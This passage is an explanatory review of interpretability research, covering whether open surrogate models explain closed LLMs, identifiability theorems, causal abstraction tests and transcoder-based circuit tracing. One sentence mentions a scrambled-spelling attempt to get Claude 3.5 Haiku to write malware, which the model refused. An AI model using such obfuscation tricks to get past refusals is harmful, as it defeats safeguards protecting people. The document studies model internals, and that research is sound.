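The team then removed one sentence at a time from each prompt, including sentences of the instructions and the question itself, and recorded the change in log-odds. There were 27,516 removals in all. They compared models at three levels:

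- Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds.
- Attribution fidelity is the r² between the changes in their log-odds.
- Mechanistic fidelity is the r² between internal quantities, such as attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier word.

The median r² over the 55 pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Every pair had a lower r² for attributions than for predictions. Even in the closest pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, r² fell from 0.96 for predictions to 0.83 for attributions.

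Noise explains little of the shortfall, since repeated runs of the same models showed that even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.91. To measure how much agreement arises without any response to a sentence's content, the team shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. An r² of 0.175 remained, mostly because removing the question moves any model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, r² was only 0.02 after shuffling, compared with 0.40 before.

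The other benchmarks gave similar results. ANLI tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, WinoGrande has them fill a blank with one of two options, and RACE is a reading test with four possible answers per question.

| Test | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, removing sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ, removing single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
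| WinoGrande | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| RACE | 0.79 | 0.33 |

The ANLI and RACE figures use a multi-output version of r², so they are not comparable with the other rows. In these two tests, interfaces also often omitted the less likely answers, so the team had to fill in values for them.

The gap was even wider when the team changed the instructions instead of removing text. On 400 ANLI questions, they replaced the standard instructions with ten alternatives. The average r² between models' log-odds rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but the r² between the shifts caused by the new instructions was only 0.09. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 under the new instructions, but their shifts had an r² of about 0.10.

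Attention patterns were much more alike, with a median r² of 0.90 between average attention weights among the five open models. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access–validity inversion because the signals that require the most access were poor evidence about what drives the answers.

The comparison puts attention at some disadvantage because attention weights are never negative, whereas removing a sentence can push the answer in either direction. When the team compared attention with only the size of the effect, attention explained about 20% of the variation. Some of that comes from the question, which gets a lot of attention and has a large effect in every model. For passage sentences alone, attention explained 12 to 14%. The distance that removing a sentence moved the surrogate's internal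 state was a better predictor. It explained 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions on those sentences.

Averaging attention across a language model's many heads also discards useful information, because each head has its own pattern of weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learned how much to rely on each head by removing random pieces of text and observing the effect. The weighted attention then predicted the effects of further removals about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. But they used a model's attention to explain that same model, so their result does not show that an open model's heads can explain a closed one.

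### Agreement on the right answer

Much of the drop from 0.72 to 0.45 occurs because accuracy raises the correlation between models' answers, not because the models differ in what their answers depend on. Accurate models give high log-odds to questions whose answer is "true" and low log-odds to the rest, so the results form two clusters. A correlation across both clusters largely measures whether both models answer correctly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that accuracy inflates agreement rates too. It doesn't inflate the correlation between attributions in this way, because any constant difference between the clusters cancels when the log-odds are subtracted.

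Chlenski and colleagues checked this by analysing the two kinds of question separately.

| BoolQ questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Most of the gap disappears when the correct answer is held constant. The gap reverses in nearly every pair of models among questions that both answer correctly. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only correct answers restricts both models' log-odds to one side of zero, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. The middle rows, which avoid this problem, suggest that models agree about as well on what a sentence contributes as on how strongly to favour the answer.

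Neither level of agreement is high. At an attribution fidelity of 0.45, one model's attributions explain less than half the variation in the other's. But prediction fidelity is a good way to choose among surrogates, because ranking the 55 pairs by it gave almost the same order as ranking them by attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. The team used Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, to explain GPT-4o, and measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of questions where this dependence was strongest, the most influential sentence was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the remaining questions. In that top third, choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, and chance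 would give 29%. Qwen's confidence could not replace this measure, because the models' most influential sentences matched no more often on the questions where Qwen was most confident.

The method works best for answers that the passage states outright. Qwen answered "true" to most questions in the top third. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't reveal that dependence. The surrogate is also least useful for explaining mistakes. In the top third, when Qwen was right and a closed model was wrong, their most influential sentences matched only 40 to 49% of the time, depending on the closed model. An auditor would therefore learn little about why a closed model got a question wrong by studying an open model that got it right.

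### Small models that explain large ones

Some studies have found much closer agreement. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, wanted to avoid the cost of running Llama 3.1 70B once for every sentence in a long context. They computed the attribution of a sentence s as

log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without s),

where Q is the question, C the context and R the response that the large model had already written. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the attributions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. As r², these are 0.88 and 0.77, while the median between Llama 3.1 8B and three larger Llama models on BoolQ was 0.45.

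The set-up probably accounts for part of the difference. Both models in *AttriBoT* score the same response, so the small model does not need to reach the answer itself. For most of the questions, only a few sentences matter, as in the BoolQ questions where Qwen worked best. The faster methods' agreement also fell less when measured against sentences people marked as important than against the large model's own attributions. This suggests some of the similarity comes from the text, because any competent reader has to use the sentence that contains the answer.

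For closed models, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, ran LIME and KernelSHAP on small models and used the results to explain large ones. They first tested on a sample whether the small model's explanations were faithful enough to the large model. They then used the small model's explanations only for inputs where both models gave the same answer, and queried the large model for the rest. The small models' explanations achieved over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own, and the procedure cut costs by up to 88%.

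That percentage can be high even if an explanation never predicts a change in the answer, because fidelity here is the accuracy with which an explanation predicts the large model's outputs on altered inputs. If GPT-4o keeps its answer on 85% of the altered inputs, an explanation that always predicts the original answer has 85% fidelity. If GPT-4o's own explanation predicts 90% of its outputs, the first explanation reaches 94% of that fidelity.

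Practical tests are more informative. The team used explanations to remove the least useful examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using the small models' explanations, and 46% by choosing at random. The small models' explanations gave about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that GPT-4o's own did. They did better at finding deliberately harmful examples in a sentiment task. Removals based on the small models' explanations left GPT-4o with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.2% using its own explanations and 87.1% after random removal.

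The approach failed on long documents in a later study, *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers deleted the words that an explanation ranked highest in contracts and scientific papers, then measured the effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Explanations from a small model scored zero. So did LIME applied directly to the large models, because a thousand queries are too few to separate the effects of thousands of words. The researchers then had the small model pick out the relevant passages and ran LIME on the large model within them. For GPT-4o on contracts, this scored 0.48, compared with 0.49 when GPT-4o also chose the passages. A small model can therefore find the relevant passages even when its own explanations fail to identify the words that affect the large model.

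*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate with 181 million parameters specifically to attribute the outputs of models such as GPT-4o mini to sentences in their prompts. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses small models to estimate how training data, rather than prompts, influence large ones.

### Identical responses, different steps

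Suppose that a surrogate responds exactly as its target does to every possible change of input, so that g(x) − g(x′) = f(x) − f(x′) for all x and x′. Holding x′ fixed and rearranging gives

g(x) = f(x) + c,

where c is a constant. Perfect agreement on responses therefore amounts to agreement on outputs over all possible inputs, apart from that constant. No further intervention on the inputs can reveal a difference between the models.

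Models that react alike when their inputs change may still compute their outputs differently. One program can calculate a² − b² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, while another multiplies a + b by a − b. For a = 5 and b = 3, both return 16, and any change to a or b affects both results equally. In the second program, overwriting the sum a + b with 10 changes the result to 20. The same change can't be made in the first program because it never calculates a + b.

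Finding this kind of difference requires intervening on internal states. Researchers have begun to use small models for this too, with uneven results. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses signals from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to locate the components that matter for a task in a 3-billion-parameter one. It reports that this transfer generally works better between Llama models than between Qwen models.

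## When does a simpler model capture the mechanism inside the black box?

The two programs for a² − b² work differently, and no test of their inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Neural networks leave less room for such differences because a network's design fixes how many units it has, how they connect and what each unit does with the numbers it receives. The network's outputs sometimes determine everything else.

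### What exact agreement reveals

A network with one hidden layer of tanh units computes

f(x) = c + Σ vᵢ tanh(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where each term in the sum is one hidden unit. Reordering the units changes the list of weights but not the function. Flipping the signs of vᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ together also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that nothing else does, provided that the network is irreducible: every unit affects the output, and no two units could merge into one. If two irreducible networks of this form agree on every input, they have the same hidden units, apart from order and sign.

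Many newer networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). Doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so the outputs can determine the weights only up to the order of the units and positive scaling. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease lies where some unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit's crease is straight, while a second-layer unit's crease can bend where it crosses a first-layer crease. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording (2020) used this geometry to reconstruct weights from the function.

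In the same year, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved a uniqueness theorem for ReLU networks whose layers never widen from one to the next and whose input and hidden layers have at least two units. The theorem holds only for some region of weight settings, and it compares those settings only with "generic" ones, which exclude certain exceptional cases. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) removed both the limit on widening and the restriction to generic settings. They also constructed ReLU networks in which every unit is needed, yet the weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. The same network design can have some weight settings that are unique in the theorem's sense and others that are not.

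A typical surrogate does not meet the conditions of these theorems. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) compares two networks with the same number of layers and the same number of units in each layer. A decision tree is not a neural network, and a smaller network has fewer layers or units. For tanh networks, Sussmann's theorem shows that a smaller network of the same form cannot exactly match an irreducible one.

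The theorems also require exact agreement. Suppose a tanh unit has an outgoing weight of 0.001. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the unit changes the output by at most 0.001, whatever its incoming weights are. Exact outputs would determine those incoming weights, but two networks that agree to within 0.002 could have completely different incoming weights for this unit.

Finally, the agreement usually has to hold over a whole region of inputs, but analysts measure fidelity on a sample. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which finitely many inputs are enough, but only for local identifiability, which means distinguishing a network from others with nearby weights. We have no reason to expect a surrogate built separately to have nearby weights.

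### Adding numbers round a dial

Networks trained separately on the same task may use different steps. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks that had learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round like hours on a clock, so that 4 + 9 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle, much as the dial places 4 at 120° and 9 at 270°.

Some networks in effect add the angles, using products such as cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which equals cos(A + B). The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. Others find the midpoint between the two points, here at 195°, and double its angle, which also gives 390°. The midpoint method works badly for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where its direction is hard to read. Networks that use it therefore combine several circles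 on which the numbers are spaced differently.

Both kinds of network can give the right answer every time, but a network's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers only if it uses midpoints.

In 2025, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed the contrast. They grouped the neurons that work with the same circle, studied them together, and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm through representations of the same shape. The disagreement is partly about how finely to describe the networks. Two networks can share a mechanism at one level of detail and differ at a finer one, so anyone who claims that a surrogate captures a mechanism has to specify which steps the claim covers.

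### Causal abstraction

Weisberg's mechanism weights presuppose a list of the internal features that two models share. Causal abstraction offers a test for whether they share them. It starts by writing both models in the same form, as structural causal models. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, follow Judea Pearl's definition, in which such a model has four parts:

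- variables, some set from outside and some computed within the model;
- a range of possible values for each variable;
- an equation for each computed variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and any noise;
- a probability distribution over the variables set from outside.

A neural network fits this definition, since each unit is a variable and the weights supply its equation. The intervention do(V = v) replaces V's equation with the constant v and leaves the other equations unchanged.

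To compare a surrogate g with a network f, an analyst needs a map τ between their variables. The map assigns each variable of g to its own group of units in f, with no unit in two groups, though some units may belong to none. It also translates the values of each group into a value of the surrogate's variable. For example, it might translate the activations of three units into "over 50" or "not over 50". The surrogate is a causal abstraction of the network if

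g(do(X = x)) = τ(f(do(U = u)))

for every variable X of the surrogate, where U is its group of units and u is any setting of them that translates to x. The same must hold for interventions on several variables at once. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the surrogate.

The assignment of units matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network a surrogate's variables are represented.

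### An interchange intervention, step by step

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and one of its units stores an intermediate result. In one account of the network, the unit stores a + b and the network then adds c. In another, the unit stores b + c and the network then adds a. Both accounts give the correct sum for every input, so both have perfect fidelity.

An interchange intervention tells them apart:

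1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It returns 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and record the value of the unit.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the unit with the recorded value and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with what each account predicts.

If the unit stores a + b, its value on the source input is 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the base input to return 12. On the rival account, the unit's value is 5 + 7 = 12, and adding the 1 from the base input gives 13. The network stores a + b and returns 12, which refutes the rival account.

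With the source input (4, 5, 6), the test would not have distinguished the two accounts. Both predict 12, because a and c have each risen by 3. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the account's prediction.

The test needs a surrogate whose intermediate quantities have proposed locations in the network. For example, the first split in a tree fitted to a lender's network might be whether the applicant is over 50. To claim that the network takes this step too, an analyst has to find units that encode whether the applicant is over 50 and show that overwriting them has the effect the tree predicts. A tree fitted only to outputs doesn't identify any such units, whereas a replacement model keeps much of the network's own layout. The analyst could instead treat the whole tree as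 one step from inputs to output. A tree that matched the network's output on every input would then satisfy the definition, but the claim would only be about the network's behaviour.

Networks rarely store a quantity in its own separate units. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that takes two pairs of objects and detects when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural procedure is to check each pair for a match and then compare the two results. Researchers found no groups of units in the trained network that held these results, but they did find the results after rotating a layer's coordinates so that each new coordinate mixed the values of many units. To copy a result, they converted the layer's activations to the new coordinates, copied the relevant ones from source to base, and converted back.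 Such a conversion is called an alignment map.

### Which scores detect a wrong mechanism?

Interchange accuracy is only one possible score. Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems whose correct simple explanations are known. One system is a gas of interacting particles, which the gas laws describe. Another simulates individual predators and prey, and the Lotka–Volterra equations describe the population totals. The others include a gene network, electronic circuits, the transistors of an old microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, the team built the map to the explanation by hand, then made invalid versions by altering the model, the map, or the conditions under which the explanation holds.

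The scores belong to four families:

- Observational scores, such as mean squared error and R², compare outputs.
- Functional scores, such as infidelity and agreement on Sobol' indices, compare responses to changes in the inputs.
- Information-theoretic scores examine, for instance, whether the explanation's variables can be read off from the system's internal states.
- Causal scores compare the effects of interventions, including interventions on internal variables.

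A good score had to give an error of at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. Scores based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid from invalid explanations and worked on the widest range of systems. Sobol' indices and several other scores gave high errors even to valid explanations.

The team's own score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), turns the definition of causal abstraction into an average:

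CAE = E[D(g(Y | do(ν)), τ(f(Y | do(μ))))].

Here ν is an intervention on the explanation g, μ is a matching intervention on the system f, Y is the set of variables to compare, and D measures the difference between their values. The average runs over randomly chosen interventions, which often set several variables at once.

CAE also tests the variables that the explanation leaves out. Omitting a variable implies that it has no influence, so the procedure sometimes overwrites the omitted variables with random values while leaving the explanation unchanged. Any resulting change in the system's translated output counts as an error.

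Méloux and colleagues checked the scores on six small examples in which a wrong account matches the system in ordinary runs.

| Example | What is wrong with the account | Interchange accuracy detects it | CAE without omitted variables detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | It omits a resource that also affects the number of prey | No | No |
| Backup route | It omits two variables that can switch on the output by another route | No | No |
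| Wrong scale | It has m = 3x instead of m = 2x, and a later step compensates | No | Yes |
| False step | It has m affecting y, but x affects both separately | Yes | Yes |
| Unreached value | It is wrong about what happens at a value of m that no input produces | Yes | Yes |
| Missing step | It has x affecting y directly, but the effect goes through m | No | Yes |

The full CAE detected all six. No observational, functional or information-theoretic score did so consistently.

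In the false-step example, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and, separately, y = 3x + 2. The wrong account computes y from m, as y = 1.5m + 0.5, which gives the same y for every x. When x = 1, both give y = 5, but if m is then set to 7, the system's y stays at 5 while the account predicts 11.

The wrong-scale example shows that interchange accuracy doesn't test whether the account's intermediate values match the system's. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the account has m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 3 into another run gives z = 9 in both, because the copied value is 6 in the system and 9 in the account. Setting m to 6 directly gives z = 9 in the system but z = 7 in the account. The account has the right steps but the wrong scale for m, and a map that multiplied the system's m by 1.5 would make it valid. The error matters to someone who wants to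 control the system by setting m, but not to someone who only wants to know the order of the steps.

Two of the results for interchange accuracy are puzzling under its usual definition. Copying can only set a variable to a value that some input produces, so the score could not detect the unreached value. It should detect the missing step, because copying m changes y in the system but not in the account. The team's version of the score probably differs from the usual one, so its poor results may not apply to every use of interchange accuracy.

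The benchmark also somewhat favours causal scores, because its small examples are the kinds of failure that causal abstraction was designed to detect. The comparison among causal scores is more informative, since it shows that even a method based on internal interventions can miss an influence that the account omits. But only two of the benchmark's systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, had omitted variables to test, so most of the evidence for the omitted-variable test comes from small examples.

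Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations, but rare errors require more. If an explanation is wrong for one in 50 random interventions, an analyst needs about 150 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. In an experiment with compiled transformers of increasing size, the number of interventions needed grew as errors became rarer, but not as the network became more complex.

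Méloux and colleagues also prove that the total error along a chain of explanations is at most the sum of the errors at each step, given a suitable measure of difference and matching distributions of interventions. If a small network approximates a large one with an error of 0.03, and a set of rules approximates the small network with an error of 0.05, the rules approximate the large network with an error of at most 0.08. No such guarantee holds if the analyst has measured only outputs on ordinary inputs.

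### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation of a network may pass an interchange test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine all, or nearly all, of its possible explanations.

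They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that get every answer right on their own. They found 85, and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average. They then took two algorithms for the task and looked for places in the network that held the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

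Some of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the numbers. Suppose a unit's value is the number of its two inputs that equal 1. The unit computes "or" if an analyst treats values of 1 or above as "on", but "and" if only 2 counts as "on". Both descriptions are correct, and both follow from the fact that the unit counts the inputs that equal 1. A network can also have two parts that can each do the whole task, in which case a method that finds two circuits has correctly described the network.

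That doesn't account for everything, since the two algorithms differ in the intermediate steps they attribute to the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 circuits in the final layers alone. Nobody can enumerate the explanations of a large language model, so it is still unclear how far the problem extends to such models.

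Méloux and colleagues consider several replies, one of which is that a pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. An engineer who needs to switch off a behaviour may not care which of two working circuits an explanation describes. The pragmatic view is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know whether the network used an applicant's postcode to reach a decision, because two explanations that both predict the decision could differ on whether it did.

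Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and a difference of one unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Stricter tests are more promising. The search for circuits removed everything outside the circuit and checked whether the rest still worked, but it did not test whether the removed parts influence the answer when they are present. CAE's test of omitted variables does check this. It would probably reject many of the 85 circuits, although it could not distinguish between accounts that include the same units and differ only in their interpretation of those units.

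### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction also depends on which alignment maps an analyst may use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
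- Different inputs always produce different states in each layer.
- Each layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is especially important. If every input produces a distinct state, the state identifies the input, and a complicated enough map can compute any variable of the algorithm from it. When the map converts the altered coordinates back into activations, it can also select a state that leads to the required output, so the map itself carries out the algorithm regardless of what the network does.

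The network that adds three numbers shows why the assumption matters. If a layer keeps only a + b and c, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same state. But b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so even an unrestricted map can't recover it from the state, and the claim that the layer stores b + c fails. If the layer also keeps a and b separately, an unrestricted map can make that claim pass. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if numerical rounding is ignored.

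They also trained such maps in practice. In their main language task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. With linear maps, accuracy followed the models' actual ability more closely during training and approached 100% only on the fully trained model.

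An analyst who allows any map will always find the mechanism they look for. The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues object that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction justifies this. They add that some networks do seem to store information in non-linear ways, so an analyst who uses only linear maps may miss a real mechanism.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They consider two circuits for the task of comparing two pairs. The first circuit computes a result for each pair and then compares the results. The second computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and also computes a result for the first pair that no later step uses. With a suitable map, the second circuit counts as an implementation of the first, because the unused result and the final answer together determine the result for the second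 pair. However, intervening on the results for the pairs then requires changing how the second circuit computes its values, rather than just overwriting a value.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives an experimenter full control over it. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in new situations, and an algorithm helps predict this only if the map fits how the system handles new inputs. For example, a child who really compares two verdicts should still succeed when the objects change from faces to arrows.

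This reply suggests a test, and Sutter and colleagues had already run a version of it. When they trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange accuracy was low. The new inputs must differ in kind from the training data, because the maps did work on unseen inputs that resembled it.

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's internal state. Suppose a layer records the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, but g has no effect on the network's choice of verb. The verb is plural when another quantity, n, is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so n = −1 for both.

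We can also describe the same state by u = g and v = n − g. For the man, u = −1 and v = 0. Copying u from the sentence about the woman changes u to 1 and leaves v at 0. Converting back gives n = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender appears to control the verb, but only because the map linked gender to number. Sutter and colleagues found a similar effect in Pythia-1B, a small language model.

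In that example, ordinary outputs would expose the false account, because the unaltered model uses a singular verb after "the woman". A false account that also gives the right outputs is more dangerous. One proposal is that language models add two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a one, as people do on paper. The units in 27 + 64 add up to 11, so there is a one to carry, while there is none in 18 + 11. If models do add this way, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

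In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with over 99% accuracy on such sums, rotations did not reliably locate a state that behaved this way, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. Within the two dimensions this map picked out, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Removing both dimensions from the layer lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems able to add without the state that passed the interchange test.

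Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use a state. Llama may also carry a one somewhere else. Still, removing a state usefully complements CAE's test of omitted variables, because it checks whether the network depends on what an account includes, while CAE's test checks whether the omitted variables affect the network.

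## Do surrogates trained on a network's internal activity keep its mechanism?

Fitting a surrogate to a network's internal values as well as its outputs rules out some wrong explanations of how the network works, even before anyone intervenes on it. For example, if a network computes a² − b² and one of its layers holds a² and b², a surrogate fitted to that layer has to produce both squares, so it can't just compute (a + b)(a − b). But it could still get the squares from a lookup table, while the network gets them by multiplying.

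Replacement models apply this idea to large networks. Researchers copy a network and replace some of its parts with simpler ones, each trained to reproduce the original part's outputs. The new parts have known positions in the network, so researchers can test them with internal interventions.

### Copying one layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers in two stages. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's numbers separately. An MLP's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts.

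Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, approximate an MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. Given the MLP's input x, the transcoder does the following:

1. It computes a score for each feature i, eᵢ · x + bᵢ, where eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector.
2. It sets negative scores to zero. The result, zᵢ, is the feature's activation.
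3. It multiplies each activation by the feature's decoder vector dᵢ and adds everything up, so that T(x) = Σ zᵢdᵢ + c.

To train the transcoder, researchers run the network on a large body of text, record what enters and leaves the MLP at each token, and minimise

L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

Like LIME's loss, the transcoder's loss adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of disagreement, but the transcoder imitates a layer inside the network. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. A sparse autoencoder has the same design as a transcoder but reproduces its own input, so it describes what a layer contains rather than what the layer does.

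Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. One feature responded to endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky".

Transcoders also make it easy to trace how one feature affects another. Feature i adds zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ) to the score of a later feature j at the same token. The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, an activation of 3 always adds 1.5 to the later feature's score by this route.

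### Replacing every MLP

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method to a whole language model at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ,

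where a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k and D_{k→ℓ} holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. The loss is

L = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ),

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output, c is a constant, and dᵢ is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined into one. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is closer to a count of active features than to a total of their activity.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it replaced all the MLPs and the original attention was kept, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts.

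That test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because obvious continuations would have raised the score. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a model with 0.6 billion parameters and its replacement, but on prompts for the tasks it studies. The two percentages come from different reference distributions, so they don't show which replacement is better.

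Errors also build up from layer to layer. Each transcoder learns from the original network's values, but in a full replacement it receives inputs that earlier transcoders have distorted. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer at every position. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator, the pictures kept their composition and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

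### Exact on one prompt

To study the network's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that prompt. They freeze the attention weights and the network's internal rescaling at their values from the original run, then add the transcoder's error, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, as a constant at every layer and token. The local model matches all the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly.

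This match is not evidence that the mechanisms agree, because the same correction works for any surrogate. If g is a surrogate and x₀ the input of interest, then

g*(x) = g(x) + f(x₀) − g(x₀)

equals f(x₀) at x₀, even if g ignores its input altogether. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the local model may use different mechanisms. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

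The share of the answer that depends on the error terms is more informative. In one of the researchers' examples, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the prompt through the features, and the rest began in error terms. In another, someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware. Almost everything the method found on the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

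### Testing the account in the original network

The local model produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku shows separate routes for the last digit and for the rough size of the sum. On the last-digit route, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which supports answers ending in 5. The other routes support answers near 92, and together the routes favour 95.

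Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by intervening on Haiku itself. They changed a feature's activation, calculated how that would change the MLP outputs, put the changed outputs into the original network and ran the rest of it. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact, as the graph predicts. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph was right about the separate routes but did not predict every answer.

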